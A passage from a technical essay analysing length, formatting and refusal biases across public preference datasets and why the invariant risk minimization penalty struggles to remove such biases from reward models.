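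The studies also use different units. Oprea and Bâra give an average gap in characters and words, Zhao's and Li's groups give the share of pairs, and Hu's group compares the lengths of preferred and rejected responses overall. Converting an average gap into a share requires the full distribution of length differences. The share also depends on how responses are paired. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and one public version pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three. Choosing a different rejected response would change the share, even with the same responses and scores (author's observation).

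### Lists, bold text and tone

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared seven surface patterns in preferred and rejected responses: length, bold text, lists, exclamation marks, links, emojis and an affirmative tone, such as opening with "Sure". They used Chatbot Arena, AlpacaEval, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, a merged collection of 700,000 pairs. They conclude that both people and GPT-4 favour long responses, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 also favours emojis and links, but people do not.

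Some of these preferences don't hold in every dataset. In UltraFeedback, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone are more common in the rejected responses. The same is true of exclamation marks in RLHFlow, but this may be the same reversal counted twice, because RLHFlow contains UltraFeedback.

The biases in UltraFeedback were weaker overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 scored each response on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average of the four scores decided the label. Labellers for the other datasets gave a single overall judgement. This explanation is plausible, but UltraFeedback also differs in its prompts and response generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method.

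Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's format preferences were typically stronger than people's. But the GPT-4 labels came from AlpacaEval and the human labels from Chatbot Arena, so they cover different responses. In AlpacaEval, one response in every pair is GPT-4's own. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 beat it only 15% of the time and Llama 3 70B, an open model, 34%. The preferred responses in AlpacaEval are therefore largely GPT-4's, so any formatting habit of GPT-4 will look like a preference of the judge (author's observation).

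Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having 25 people and GPT-4 judge the same answers. They told GPT-4 to write one set of concise answers and one set of detailed answers, and the judges compared each set with the ordinary reference answers.

| Judge | Concise answers won | Detailed answers won | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8% | 61.6% | 50.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 16.0% | 65.8% | 49.9 points |

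People favoured detail about as strongly as GPT-4 did. The two preferences were also nearly equal in strength for answers from Llama 3 70B, but people favoured detail more strongly than GPT-4 did for answers from Qwen1.5 72B (author's calculations). Combining human-labelled and AI-labelled sources may therefore add little variation in length bias.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that, with length held constant, headings, lists and bold text raise a response's chance of winning in Chatbot Arena by 19 percentage points, and that the two responses differ in this formatting in 45% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people also favoured structured responses in Skywork. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, now estimates separate effects for answer length, headings, bold text and lists in the Bradley–Terry regression behind its rankings, so that a model's score depends less on style.

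Models vary widely in how often they format their responses. Among five high-ranking models on AlpacaEval, Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 54% to 96% of answers and emojis in 0.4% to 9%. If all the models that wrote a dataset's responses use bold text in nearly every answer, the labels will provide little evidence of whether labellers like it.

Tone has much less influence in HH-RLHF. Oprea and Bâra found that being preferred had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with politeness markers. Toxic language was rare in both preferred and rejected replies, though the most toxic replies were more often rejected.

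Agreement with the user is harder to measure than formatting, because a response can open with an affirmative such as "Sure" to accept the task without endorsing the user's opinions. Lamparth and colleagues studied the link between length and sycophancy in eight language models, and they argue that spurious features generally correlate with one another and carry some information about quality. They also note that estimates of how much a reward relies on a feature depend on who labelled the responses.

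### Which preferences reverse?

*What's In My Human Feedback?* covers seven datasets: HH-RLHF, PRISM, Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, Reddit data from SHP, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the Tulu 3 mixture. For each pair of responses, its method subtracts one text embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) from the other and expresses the difference using a few of 32 learned features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

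The table sets similar features side by side. The figures are changes in the chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Feature | Favoured | Disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | HH-RLHF, for violent or illegal requests (complying instead: −14) | Chatbot Arena (−31) |
| Informal language | Reddit (+7) | HH-RLHF and PRISM |
| Encouragement or anecdotes instead of practical steps | Reddit (+10) | Community Alignment (practical steps instead of mindset advice: +17) |
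| Definite answers | Reddit (+8); HH-RLHF (uncertain or evasive answers: −14) | PRISM, for opinions (−8) |

These contrasts are larger than the measured differences in length bias between text datasets, but they are limited evidence. The researchers learned the features separately for each dataset, so "refusal" in one is only roughly the same feature as "refusal" in another. They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. The features account for only about two-thirds of what a trained reward model can predict beyond chance, so they may miss other biases.

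The datasets differ on refusals partly because their prompts differ. In many HH-RLHF prompts, the user asks for help with something harmful, and a refusal is often the better response. In Chatbot Arena, users tend to vote against refusals even when the alternative is toxic. Refusing when appropriate is part of response quality, so a developer would not want to discard refusal as a spurious cue, but an invariance penalty might suppress it anyway.

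Opposite preferences can also cancel within one dataset. HH-RLHF annotators generally disliked evasive answers but preferred them when the request was unethical. Oprea and Bâra found refusal language in 72–73% of both preferred and rejected texts and concluded that refusals barely affect preference, but the two tendencies could offset each other in these overall rates. The high rates also suggest that their detector counted refusals in the earlier conversation that both texts share (author's inference).

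The preferences a dataset can reveal depend on how its responses were generated. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, but their responses vary in different ways. PRISM's 21 models differ in style, tone and whether they engage with a sensitive question. In Community Alignment, a single model produced four answers with different values, so they share a style but differ in substance, such as how much they stress sustainability.

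A missing bias therefore doesn't always mean that labellers are indifferent. If both responses in every pair had the same length, the longer-preferred rate would be undefined, and the weight given to length would not affect the reward gap within any pair. Such a source would give no direct evidence against a length bias learned from other sources (author's derivation).

### Why there are fewer distinct sources than datasets

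Merged collections cause the most serious overlap. RLHFlow contains cleaned versions of at least eight datasets, including HH-RLHF, SHP, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. Suppose a collection C consists of a share w of pairs from source A and the rest from source B. For any reward model, the quantity that IRMv1 squares is then

mean_C(m·σ(−m)) = w·mean_A(m·σ(−m)) + (1 − w)·mean_B(m·σ(−m)),

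where m is the margin. If the quantity is zero in A and in B, it is also zero in C. Adding C as a third environment therefore imposes no new requirement, however large C is (author's derivation). Using C in place of A and B is worse, because it turns two environments into one. A developer who treats RLHFlow as a single source loses every difference among its eight or more parts.

Hu and colleagues list 14 datasets, but the list falls to ten (author's count) without the second version of UltraFeedback and three merged collections, one of which is RLHFlow's. The collections do contain some data that appear nowhere else on the list, such as PKU-SafeRLHF, but a developer would have to separate those parts to use them as environments. One of the remaining ten, HC3, pairs human answers with ChatGPT's so that researchers can study how they differ, rather than to record which answer someone preferred.

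Overlap can be easy to miss in published experiments too. Shen and colleagues tested their method for reducing length bias on what they describe as two datasets, HH-RLHF and rm-static, but rm-static is a split of HH-RLHF. The two may differ somewhat in their mix of prompts, but their replies and labels come from the same collection effort.

Datasets also vary less when they share an AI judge. If the same version of GPT-4 labels two datasets under the same instructions, it judges a given pair by the same standard in both. The datasets can still differ in their prompts and responses, but not in how the judge weighs length against quality (author's observation). This is close to covariate shift, where IRM and pooled training approach the same predictor. Labels from a reward model have the same problem, because they carry whatever bias the model learned from its training data.

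Datasets that contain responses from the same model also share that model's style. GPT-4's answers are the preferred responses in the modified HH-RLHF and the reference answers in AlpacaEval. If they usually win in both datasets, the winning responses will be similar in style even though most of their prompts differ.

Shared prompts are probably the least harmful kind of overlap. RLCD starts from HH-RLHF's prompts, as Singhal and colleagues note, but it has its own responses and picks the preferred one differently, so the two datasets' biases can still differ. Of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, 129 come from Anthropic's helpfulness test set, so a developer who trains on HH-RLHF and tests on AlpacaEval is not testing on entirely new kinds of question.

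When datasets are merged, a source's share of the pairs is also a poor guide to how much of its bias a reward model will learn. Zhang and colleagues found that adding deliberately biased pairs amounting to less than 1% of a preference dataset was enough to give the reward model a strong format bias. This can happen when few pairs in the rest of the data differ in that format, so that little counteracts the biased examples (author's explanation).

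A developer who wants four sources with little known overlap could choose HH-RLHF, SHP, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback in their original forms (author's selection). Their labels come from annotators, Reddit votes, website users and GPT-4, respectively. Reddit users wrote the responses in SHP, and different sets of language models generated those in the other three. Refusals and informality are preferred in some of these datasets and dispreferred in others. But the preferred response tends to be longer in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback, the three datasets where the direction of the length preference is clear.

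## How much signal do three or four preference sources give the penalty?

Four preference sources whose longer-preferred rates lie between 0.56 and 0.62 give a length-based reward about a hundredth of the penalty that colour incurs on Colored MNIST. A large λ can make up for a small penalty, but only if quality predicts the labels about equally well in every source. When labellers differ in how often they make mistakes, the penalty removes quality before it removes length. (Derivations and calculations below are the author's own unless a source is named.)

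### The penalty on a reward for length

Take a reward model that looks only at which response is longer, and gives the longer one a reward that is higher by a. The margin is then +a on the share p_e of pairs in which the longer response won, and −a on the rest. For margins of a single size, the derivative that IRMv1 squares in source e reduces to

a·(σ(a) − p_e).

Here σ(a) is the rate at which the model expects the longer response to win, and p_e is the rate at which it does win. Averaged over sources, the penalty is

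a²·[(σ(a) − p̄)² + Var(p_e)],

where p̄ is the average rate and Var(p_e) is the variance of the rates across sources. Pooled training with equally weighted sources sets σ(a) = p̄, so the first term disappears and the penalty is a²·Var(p_e).

Suppose the four rates are 0.56, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. Their mean is 0.59 and their variance is 0.0005. The pooled gap is a = log(0.59/0.41) = 0.364, so the penalty is 0.364² × 0.0005 = 0.000066. For a colour-only classifier on Colored MNIST, the rates are 0.8 and 0.9, the gap is 1.73 and the variance is 0.0025, so the penalty is 0.0075, as computed earlier.

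The penalty on colour is about 114 times as large. A factor of 5 comes from the greater variance, and a factor of 23 comes from a², because colour is a much stronger cue than length. So the sources' similarity only partly explains why the penalty on length is so small.

The first term in the bracket matters during training, before the reward model has settled. It measures miscalibration that all sources share, and it equals the second term when σ(a) is off by 2.2 percentage points. A reward model that is overconfident about length by that much in every source therefore incurs the same penalty as one that is calibrated on average but subject to all the variation among these four sources. In the first case, a lower penalty would not indicate whether length is stable.

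### How large λ has to be

A reward that ignores length altogether has no penalty and a loss of log 2, or 0.6931. The pooled length reward has a loss of 0.6769. Length therefore lowers the loss by 0.0163 and stops being worth its penalty when λ exceeds 0.0163/0.000066, which is about 246. Letting the gap a adjust as λ rises gives the same threshold. Just below it the best gap is 0.34, and just above it the best gap is 0.02. For colour, the corresponding threshold is about 36. (The earlier figure of 19 for Colored MNIST compared colour with the shape of the digit, which is a better alternative than a constant score.)

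A short approximation shows what the threshold depends on. If the average rate is ½ + δ and δ is small, the cue lowers the loss by about 2δ², and the pooled gap is about 4δ. The threshold is then

λ ≈ 2δ²/(16δ²·Var(p_e)) = 1/(8·Var(p_e)).

The strength of the cue cancels out of the formula, so the point at which a weak cue drops out depends on how much its rate varies between sources. Here the formula gives 250, close to the exact value of 246. For a cue as strong as colour, it gives 50, which is too high.

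If the rates are equal, the variance is zero and a length reward incurs no penalty at the pooled optimum, so no value of λ removes the length reward.

If the rates differ slightly, as in the example, there is a signal, but it matters only when λ is large. Doubling the differences, to rates of 0.53, 0.57, 0.61 and 0.65, would lower the threshold to about 61. Adding more sources helps only if they extend the range. A fifth source with a typical rate of 0.59 would raise the threshold to about 307, because the average variance falls, while one with no length bias, at 0.50, would lower it to about 73.

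In the remaining case, there are more biases than the E − 1 differences between sources can expose. Some combination of them then stays in the reward at any λ, as in the earlier example with length, lists and tone. A threshold estimated for length alone would be misleading, because length can be part of that combination.

The threshold of 246 also assumes that length is the only feature. If there is also a quality feature that agrees with the label 72.5% of the time in every source, and quality and length are independent once the winner is known, the weight on length shrinks smoothly as λ grows instead of dropping out suddenly. At λ of roughly 500, length still has half its pooled weight. The penalty is computed from one number per source, and the stable quality feature contributes most of it.

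### What the measured rates imply

The rates of 0.56 to 0.62 are illustrative, but measured rates are no further apart. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) examines 155,577 single-turn pairs from Arena, with ties removed. The preferred response had fewer characters in 40.3% of them. The remaining pairs include some of equal length, so the longer response was preferred in at most 59.7%. Counting words instead of characters changes the figure by only 0.2 points.

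The HH-RLHF split that Zhao and colleagues measured has a rate of 58%. With these two sources alone, the variance is 0.00007 and the penalty is 0.000009, so λ would have to exceed about 1,700. The true threshold could be quite different, since the two studies may have counted length differently, which could easily account for the 1.7-point difference between their rates.

Average lengths suggest more variation than this. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists the mean lengths of preferred and rejected responses, in tokens (the word fragments that language models process):

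| Source | Labeller | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 82.2 | 73.6 | 12% |
| HelpSteer | People | 116.4 | 89.3 | 30% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 279.5 | 211.1 | 32% |

The preferred response is longer on average in all three, but the relative difference is much smaller in HH-RLHF. These averages don't determine how often the longer response is preferred, because a few very long preferred responses could produce a 30% difference even if the longer response won only slightly more than half the time. Still, the averages make it plausible that a source like HelpSteer would widen the range beyond the two measured rates.

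Using a single gap a is also a simplification, because real reward models' scores depend on how much longer a response is. Hu and colleagues had ten reward models score GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers. The average scores were 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09, and every model scored the concise answers lowest and the detailed ones highest. The gap of 2.07 between ordinary and concise answers corresponds to a predicted 89% preference for the ordinary ones, although the models use different scales and the concise answers also contain less information. Since the penalty weights each pair by its margin, pairs with very unequal lengths would count for more than the overall rate suggests. Two sources with the same rate could still differ on those pairs.

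### Can training detect a two-point difference?

Estimating the rates themselves takes a moderate amount of data. With n pairs in each of two sources, the standard error of the difference between their rates is √(2 × 0.59 × 0.41/n), so a difference of two percentage points equals two standard errors when n is about 4,800. With that many pairs, a two-standard-error threshold would detect a real two-point difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,500 pairs per source.

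Most public datasets are larger than this, even allowing for the repeated prompts in sources such as SHP.

Estimating the penalty during training is harder, because each step uses only a small batch. Driss and colleagues trained their reward models in batches of 128 pairs. Divided evenly among four sources, that leaves 32 pairs per source. If a developer computes the derivative from those 32 pairs and squares it, sampling error adds

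a²·p_e·(1 − p_e)/32

to the penalty on average. For length this comes to 0.0010, or 15 times the actual signal of 0.000066.

This extra term would be just as large even if all four sources were random samples from one dataset, and it penalizes every feature. With n pairs per source in a batch, it makes a constant score preferable to any weak cue once λ exceeds about n/2, which is 16 here. For a quality feature with 72.5% agreement, the threshold is 18. A developer who set λ to 246 to remove length would therefore remove nearly every feature.

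Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by estimating the penalty from two separate batches and multiplying the two derivatives instead of squaring one. Errors in the two batches are independent, so their product averages to zero and the estimate is correct on average. But if we split each source's 32 pairs into two groups of 16, the noise in one step is again about 15 times the signal. Averaging over roughly 900 steps would make the signal twice its standard error, if the reward model stayed fixed. One pass through the 155,577 Arena pairs takes about 1,200 steps at this batch size.

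Using larger batches only to compute the penalty would help. With 4,800 pairs per source, the error from squaring the estimate would be only about a tenth of the signal, but each step would have to score 19,200 pairs across four sources.

### Why quality can drop out before length

So far, quality has been equally reliable in every source. Suppose instead that a quality feature agrees with the label in 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of pairs because some groups of labellers make more mistakes than others. The same formula applies, with quality in place of length:

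| Feature | Agreement with the label | Pooled gap | Penalty | λ at which it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.000066 | 246 |
| Quality | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.0029 | 36 |

Taken alone, quality drops out at a λ of about 36, while length remains worth its penalty until λ is nearly seven times as large. For quality to drop out after length, the standard deviation of its agreement rate would have to be smaller than length's, at no more than about two percentage points.

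Labellers with identical tastes could produce both sets of rates. For example, four groups might all prefer the better response 80% of the time and the longer one 62% of the time, but record the wrong answer at random on 0%, 8%, 17% and 25% of pairs respectively. These mistakes pull both rates towards one half and produce the eight rates in the table. The length rates then differ between groups even though length is no less stable than quality.

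Random mistakes affect every reward model in the same way. A mistake changes the sign of the margin m, and the quantity in the penalty can be written as

m·σ(−m) = m/2 − (m/2)·tanh(m/2).

The last term is the same for m and −m, so labeling mistakes change only the average of m/2. If M is the average margin on correctly recorded labels and f_e is the error rate in source e, the derivatives in two sources differ by (f_e − f_e′)·M. When the error rates differ, both derivatives can be zero only if M is zero, and then the average of m·tanh(m/2) must be zero too. That average is positive unless every margin is zero, so only a constant score has zero penalty, however good the available features are.

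*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists collapse to invariant but uninformative features as one way invariant objectives fail. Unequal labelling errors make this collapse the correct solution to the IRM problem, so better optimisation would not prevent it.

Arjovsky and colleagues allow the amount of label noise to vary between environments, as long as the average label, given its causes, stays the same. In regression, extra noise with mean zero satisfies this condition. With labels of +1 and −1, random mistakes at rate f_e multiply the average label by 1 − 2f_e, so error rates that differ between environments violate it. Colored MNIST avoids the problem because its designers flipped 25% of the labels in every environment.

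The outcome can be worse if careless labellers also rely more on length. In this example, the quality rates stay at 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, but the length rates are reversed to 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56. Quality and length are again assumed to be independent given the winner. The table compares four rewards, and the weights are how much higher each reward scores the better response and the longer one.

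| Reward | Quality weight | Length weight | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.575 | 0.0021 |
| Quality only | 0.97 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.0029 |
| Mostly length | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.639 | under 0.0000001 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

Adding length to quality lowers both the loss and the penalty here, so the quality-only reward is worse than the pooled one at every λ. From each source to the next, quality's agreement rises by five points and length's falls by two. These changes cancel when length has 2.5 times the weight of quality, which is why the penalty on the third reward almost vanishes. The third reward scores better than the pooled one once λ exceeds about 30.

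When the better response is shorter, the pooled reward ranks it higher, while the mostly-length reward ranks the longer response higher. The pooled reward orders 72.5% of the training pairs correctly, compared with 59% for the mostly-length reward. A developer who raised λ to suppress the effect of length would get a reward model that always ranked the longer response higher.

### How much labeller reliability varies

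Agreement rates from real datasets show that differences of several points are likely. In Driss and colleagues' data, labels from the language model Gemini 3 Flash matched the human choice in 68.1% of the Arena pairs. If people and the model erred independently and equally often, each would be right about 80% of the time. If the model made no mistakes, people would be right only 68.1% of the time. Some of the disagreement must also reflect differences in taste, so neither figure measures accuracy alone.

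*JudgmentBench* (2026) compares ways to assess quality, using outputs that its designers generated at different quality levels. People preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons. Agreement was much higher in *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about code repositories, where human and language-model panels reached the same verdict in 88.2% of comparisons between systems, with ties allowed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.725.

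| Source | What agrees with what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | People and Gemini 3 Flash, on pairs of responses | 68.1% |
| *JudgmentBench* | People and the intended quality order | 66.9% |
| *DeepRepoQA* | A human panel and a language-model panel, on pairs of systems | 88.2% |

The three percentages measure different things, so comparing them directly would overstate how much labellers differ. Panels average out individual mistakes, and whole systems may be easier to tell apart than single responses. But if a developer combined casual website votes with expert panel verdicts, the reliability of those labels would probably differ by far more than two points.

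*JudgmentBench* also shows how hard it can be to separate length from quality. The longer output was the higher-quality one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. In such a source, length and quality are practically the same feature, so their agreement rates can differ by at most 0.7 percentage points. To separate them, the researchers generated new versions that reversed which output was longer and had returning annotators judge the pairs again. They warn that even this doesn't isolate length, because rewriting an output to a target word count can change its quality.

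Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on several preference sources, and the models' accuracies are the closest thing to comparable figures across sources: 61.5% on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Treating these as agreement rates for a single feature gives a threshold of about 20. Part of that accuracy comes from length. When the researchers balanced length differences between preferred and rejected responses in the training data, accuracy fell to 52.6%, 61.9% and 73.1%. The spread between sources widened slightly, and the threshold would be about 17.

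Those thresholds are probably too low, because part of the roughly 20-point range in agreement may come from wider quality gaps. The penalty tolerates these, but a single gap a can't represent them. Even if labelling errors accounted for only a quarter of the range, agreement would still have a standard deviation of about two points, right at the limit where quality and length drop out together.

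Differences between human and AI labellers seem to affect the labels' reliability more than their length bias. In *DeepRepoQA*, the gap between language-model and human scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with answer length, so length explained about 3% of the gap's variation. Mixing the two kinds of labels could therefore increase the penalty on quality while adding little to the penalty on length.

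### Image datasets have the signal but little pooled bias

In the three datasets about images that Li and colleagues studied, the longer response was preferred 31.5%, 59.8% and 67.8% of the time. The variance of these rates is 0.024, almost 50 times that of the four illustrative text sources. Length would drop out of the model at a λ of only about 5.

However, the penalty would have little length bias to remove. With equal weights, the average rate is 53%, so pooled training gives the longer response a reward advantage of only 0.12, which lowers the loss by 0.0018. The reversed dataset, POVID, supplies most of the variation the penalty needs but cancels most of the bias in the pooled data. Without POVID, the average rate rises to 63.8% and the threshold to about 75. Weighting the datasets by size could leave more bias if POVID were the smaller dataset.

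The order in which features drop out looks better here than for text, but a λ of 10 would remove length and leave the other misleading text cues in these datasets. The reward models with access to the pictures were 87%, 100% and 87% accurate on held-out pairs from their own datasets. Treated as one feature, what they learned would drop out at a λ of about 19, well after length, but that feature consists largely of those text cues.

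### What the correlation-range diagnostic would report

Zhou and colleagues' diagnostic is easy to apply to the figures above. If a cue always favours one of the two responses, its correlation with the label is 2p_e − 1, so the range of that correlation is twice the difference between the highest and lowest p_e.

| Feature and sources | Lowest and highest rate | Correlation range |
|---|---|---|
| Length, HH-RLHF split and Arena | 0.580, 0.597 | 0.03 |
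| Length, illustrative text sources | 0.56, 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Colour, Colored MNIST training data | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Quality, illustrative text sources | 0.65, 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Reward-model accuracy, WebGPT to RLCD | 0.615, 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Length, image datasets | 0.315, 0.678 | 0.73 |

Zhou and colleagues expect simple screening to work well when stable predictive features are clearly separated from varying spurious ones. The features are separated in the text sources, but length, the spurious feature, has the smallest range, and the best available stand-in for quality has a range about ten times as large. Screening by this rule would again mistake quality for the spurious feature.

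Refusals vary more than either. Among pairs in which only one response refuses, the refusal is preferred at a rate of 0.64 in HH-RLHF (+14 points) and 0.19 in Chatbot Arena (−31), which gives a correlation range of 0.90. The range over all pairs is smaller because most pairs don't differ in this way. If a share s of pairs differ on a feature, its correlation over the whole dataset is multiplied by √s. With a share of 5% in both sources (an assumed figure), the range for refusals would be 0.20.

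Rarity protects a feature from the penalty too. Pairs that don't differ on it contribute nothing to the derivative, so its penalty shrinks with s², while its benefit to the loss shrinks only with s. The threshold becomes approximately

λ ≈ 1/(8·s·Var(p_e)).

For refusals, that is about 49 if 5% of pairs differ and under 3 if all of them do. Even at 5%, a developer raising λ would lose the reward model's preferences about refusals long before its preference for length.

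## Does the penalty still differ from pooled training in a large network?

In a large network, the invariance penalty can be close to zero for a reward model that still relies on length, even if the preference sources are numerous and varied enough to meet the conditions of the linear theorems. A nonlinear model can ignore length on responses like those in the training data and still rely on it elsewhere. The penalty is also a single number per source, so errors within a source can cancel and leave it near zero. A network that memorises its training pairs has almost no penalty, whatever it relies on. In experiments, IRM clearly beat pooled training when researchers built the environments around a known cue, but rarely when the environments were existing datasets.

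### Invariance that holds only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their Gaussian two-class model to data that are any one-to-one function of the hidden features. They then constructed a predictor that has almost no penalty but fails on distant data. When every spurious feature has variance 1, the construction works as follows:

1. Draw a ball around each training environment's spurious mean μ_e, and another around −μ_e for the opposite class. Each has radius √(ε·d_s), where ε is a number above 1.
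2. If an example's spurious features fall inside any ball, use only the invariant features.
3. Otherwise, use all the features, with the weights that pooled training would give them.

In high dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie about √d_s from its mean, so the balls contain nearly all the training data. The share outside is at most

p = exp(−d_s·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With 100 spurious directions and ε = 2, p is about four in a million (author's calculation). On the rest of the training data, the predictor is identical to the best invariant one.

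The penalty on this false predictor is of order p², because only the examples outside the balls contribute to the gradient. Those examples also make its loss lower than the invariant predictor's, by an amount of order p. When p is tiny, the false predictor therefore scores better on the objective unless λ is of order 1/p or larger (author's derivation). Rosenfeld and colleagues add that telling the two predictors apart would take exponentially many samples.

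If a test environment's spurious mean is at least (√ε + δ)·√d_s from every μ_e and −μ_e, for some δ > 0, almost all of its data fall outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like one from pooled training. If the biases there are also reversed and strong enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks rapidly as δ grows.

That distance is hard to reach with preference data. A source that reversed the training biases at their original strength would not be far enough away, because its pairs would fall inside the balls around −μ_e. With the eight biases counted earlier, and with ε = 2 and δ = 1, the new source's mean would have to lie 6.8 standard deviations from every training mean. In the example with sources A, B and C, the means were only about 1.0 to 1.1 from the origin (author's calculations).

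The construction also doesn't carry over directly to reward models. Suppose a predictor ignores length differences of up to 400 words but favors the longer response when the difference is larger. Given three equally good responses of 100, 400 and 700 words, it would rate the first two as equal and the last two as equal, but the third above the first. No reward model can do this, because the reward gap between the first and third responses must equal the sum of the other two gaps, which are both zero.

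However, a reward model can have a similar flaw. It could ignore length up to 800 words and reward each additional word. If only 1% of training pairs contained a response that long, the effect on each source's derivative would be of order 0.01 and the effect on the penalty of order 0.0001. A language model trained against this reward could still learn to write more than 800 words (author's example). Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that predictors with this kind of flaw exist, but leave open whether training would find them.

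### Errors that cancel within an environment

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure that occurs even without distant data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit X₁ represents the digit's shape and differs from Y with probability α in every environment. The bit X₂ represents colour and differs from Y with probability β_e, which varies between environments. For preference pairs, X₁ could indicate which response is better, and X₂ could indicate which is longer.

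Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different values of β_e are enough to determine which predictors are truly invariant. With α = 0.25 and β_e = 0.1 and 0.2, as in Colored MNIST, IRMv1 with an unlimited λ finds the right predictor. With α = 0.1 and β_e = 0.2 and 0.25, it finds a different one. The table gives each predictor's estimate of Y when X₁ = 1 (the sign changes when X₁ = −1) and its loss, which is half the mean squared error.

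| Predictor | Estimate, X₂ = 1 | Estimate, X₂ = −1 | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Here the penalty makes the problem worse. Pooled training gives X₂ a weight of 0.25, and under the penalty this weight rises to 0.33 as λ grows (author's calculation). When the relation between X₂ and the label reverses, IRMv1 has a higher loss than pooled training.

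The algebra shows why more environments don't help (author's derivation). Let a be the estimate when the two bits agree and b the estimate when they disagree. With α = 0.1, the penalty in an environment with flip rate β is zero when

(0.9 − 0.8β)·a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)·b² = (0.9 − β)·a + (β − 0.1)·b.

If this holds for two values of β, it holds for every β, because both sides are linear in β. The terms containing β then require 0.8(b² − a²) = b − a, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. The solutions with a = b are the truly invariant predictor and the constant zero. The other two are a = 0.956, b = 0.294 and a = 0.294, b = 0.956. Adding more environments leaves the same four solutions, and IRMv1 selects the one with the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues calculate that this is the truly invariant predictor only if the average β is between 0.29 and 0.71.

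The false solution passes because its errors cancel. At β = 0.2, the true average of Y is 0.946 when both bits are 1 and 0.385 when only X₁ is 1. The predictor estimates 0.956 and 0.294, so it is overconfident when the bits agree and underconfident when they disagree (author's calculation). The full two-level IRM problem rules out the false solution because it lets the classifier correct each estimate separately. In *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) proved that solving the two-level problem minimises the worst-case loss under certain conditions, but this example shows that IRMv1 can miss the two-level solution.

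This failure occurs only when the labels are very reliable. The extra solutions exist only if α is below 14.6% with squared loss, or below 8.3% with the Bradley–Terry loss (author's calculation). Kamath and colleagues found the failure with logistic loss at α = 5%. A quality feature that agrees with the label in 65% to 80% of pairs, as in the earlier example, is well outside this range. Synthetic sources with nearly error-free labels could be inside it, although a two-bit model is only a rough guide to a reward model with many continuous features.

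Kamath and colleagues also trained small neural networks on both versions of Colored MNIST, with 100 random choices of settings. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than pooled training on the original version. On the version with α = 0.1, the two methods performed about equally, and the network with the lowest training objective did no better on the test data than a constant prediction. They point out that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen IRM's settings partly by test accuracy, which gave IRM an advantage in the original comparison.

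### When the network fits every training label

If a network orders every training pair correctly with a margin of s, the derivative in each source has size s·σ(−s), which peaks at s = 1.28 and then falls towards zero. The penalty is 0.078 at the peak, 0.001 at a margin of 5 and 0.0000002 at a margin of 10 (author's calculation). These values are the same whether the margins come from quality, length or memorised wording.

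*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the total training loss is at most δ, the squared derivative in every environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the derivative can change. Low training loss therefore guarantees a low penalty. In the paper's Colored MNIST experiment, the IRMv1 penalty approached zero over the last 50 passes through the data, yet IRMv1 had lower test accuracy than two modified penalties whose values stayed higher.

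*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows that the environments matter little once a model can fit every training label. The paper analyses a linear model with squared loss, two environments, and invariant, spurious and purely random features. If the features outnumber the training examples, some set of weights fits every label exactly, so the loss and the penalty are zero in both environments. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model that ignores the invariant features can also reach zero loss and zero penalty. The proof makes no assumption about how the environments differ.

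Their experiment on Colored MNIST varied the width of a network's hidden layers from 64 to 640 units. The test accuracy of pooled training rose steadily with width, but IRM's fell once the width exceeded 160, while its training accuracy kept rising. Zhou, Lin and colleagues propose limiting how many weights the network can use throughout training, so that it cannot encode all the spurious and random features.

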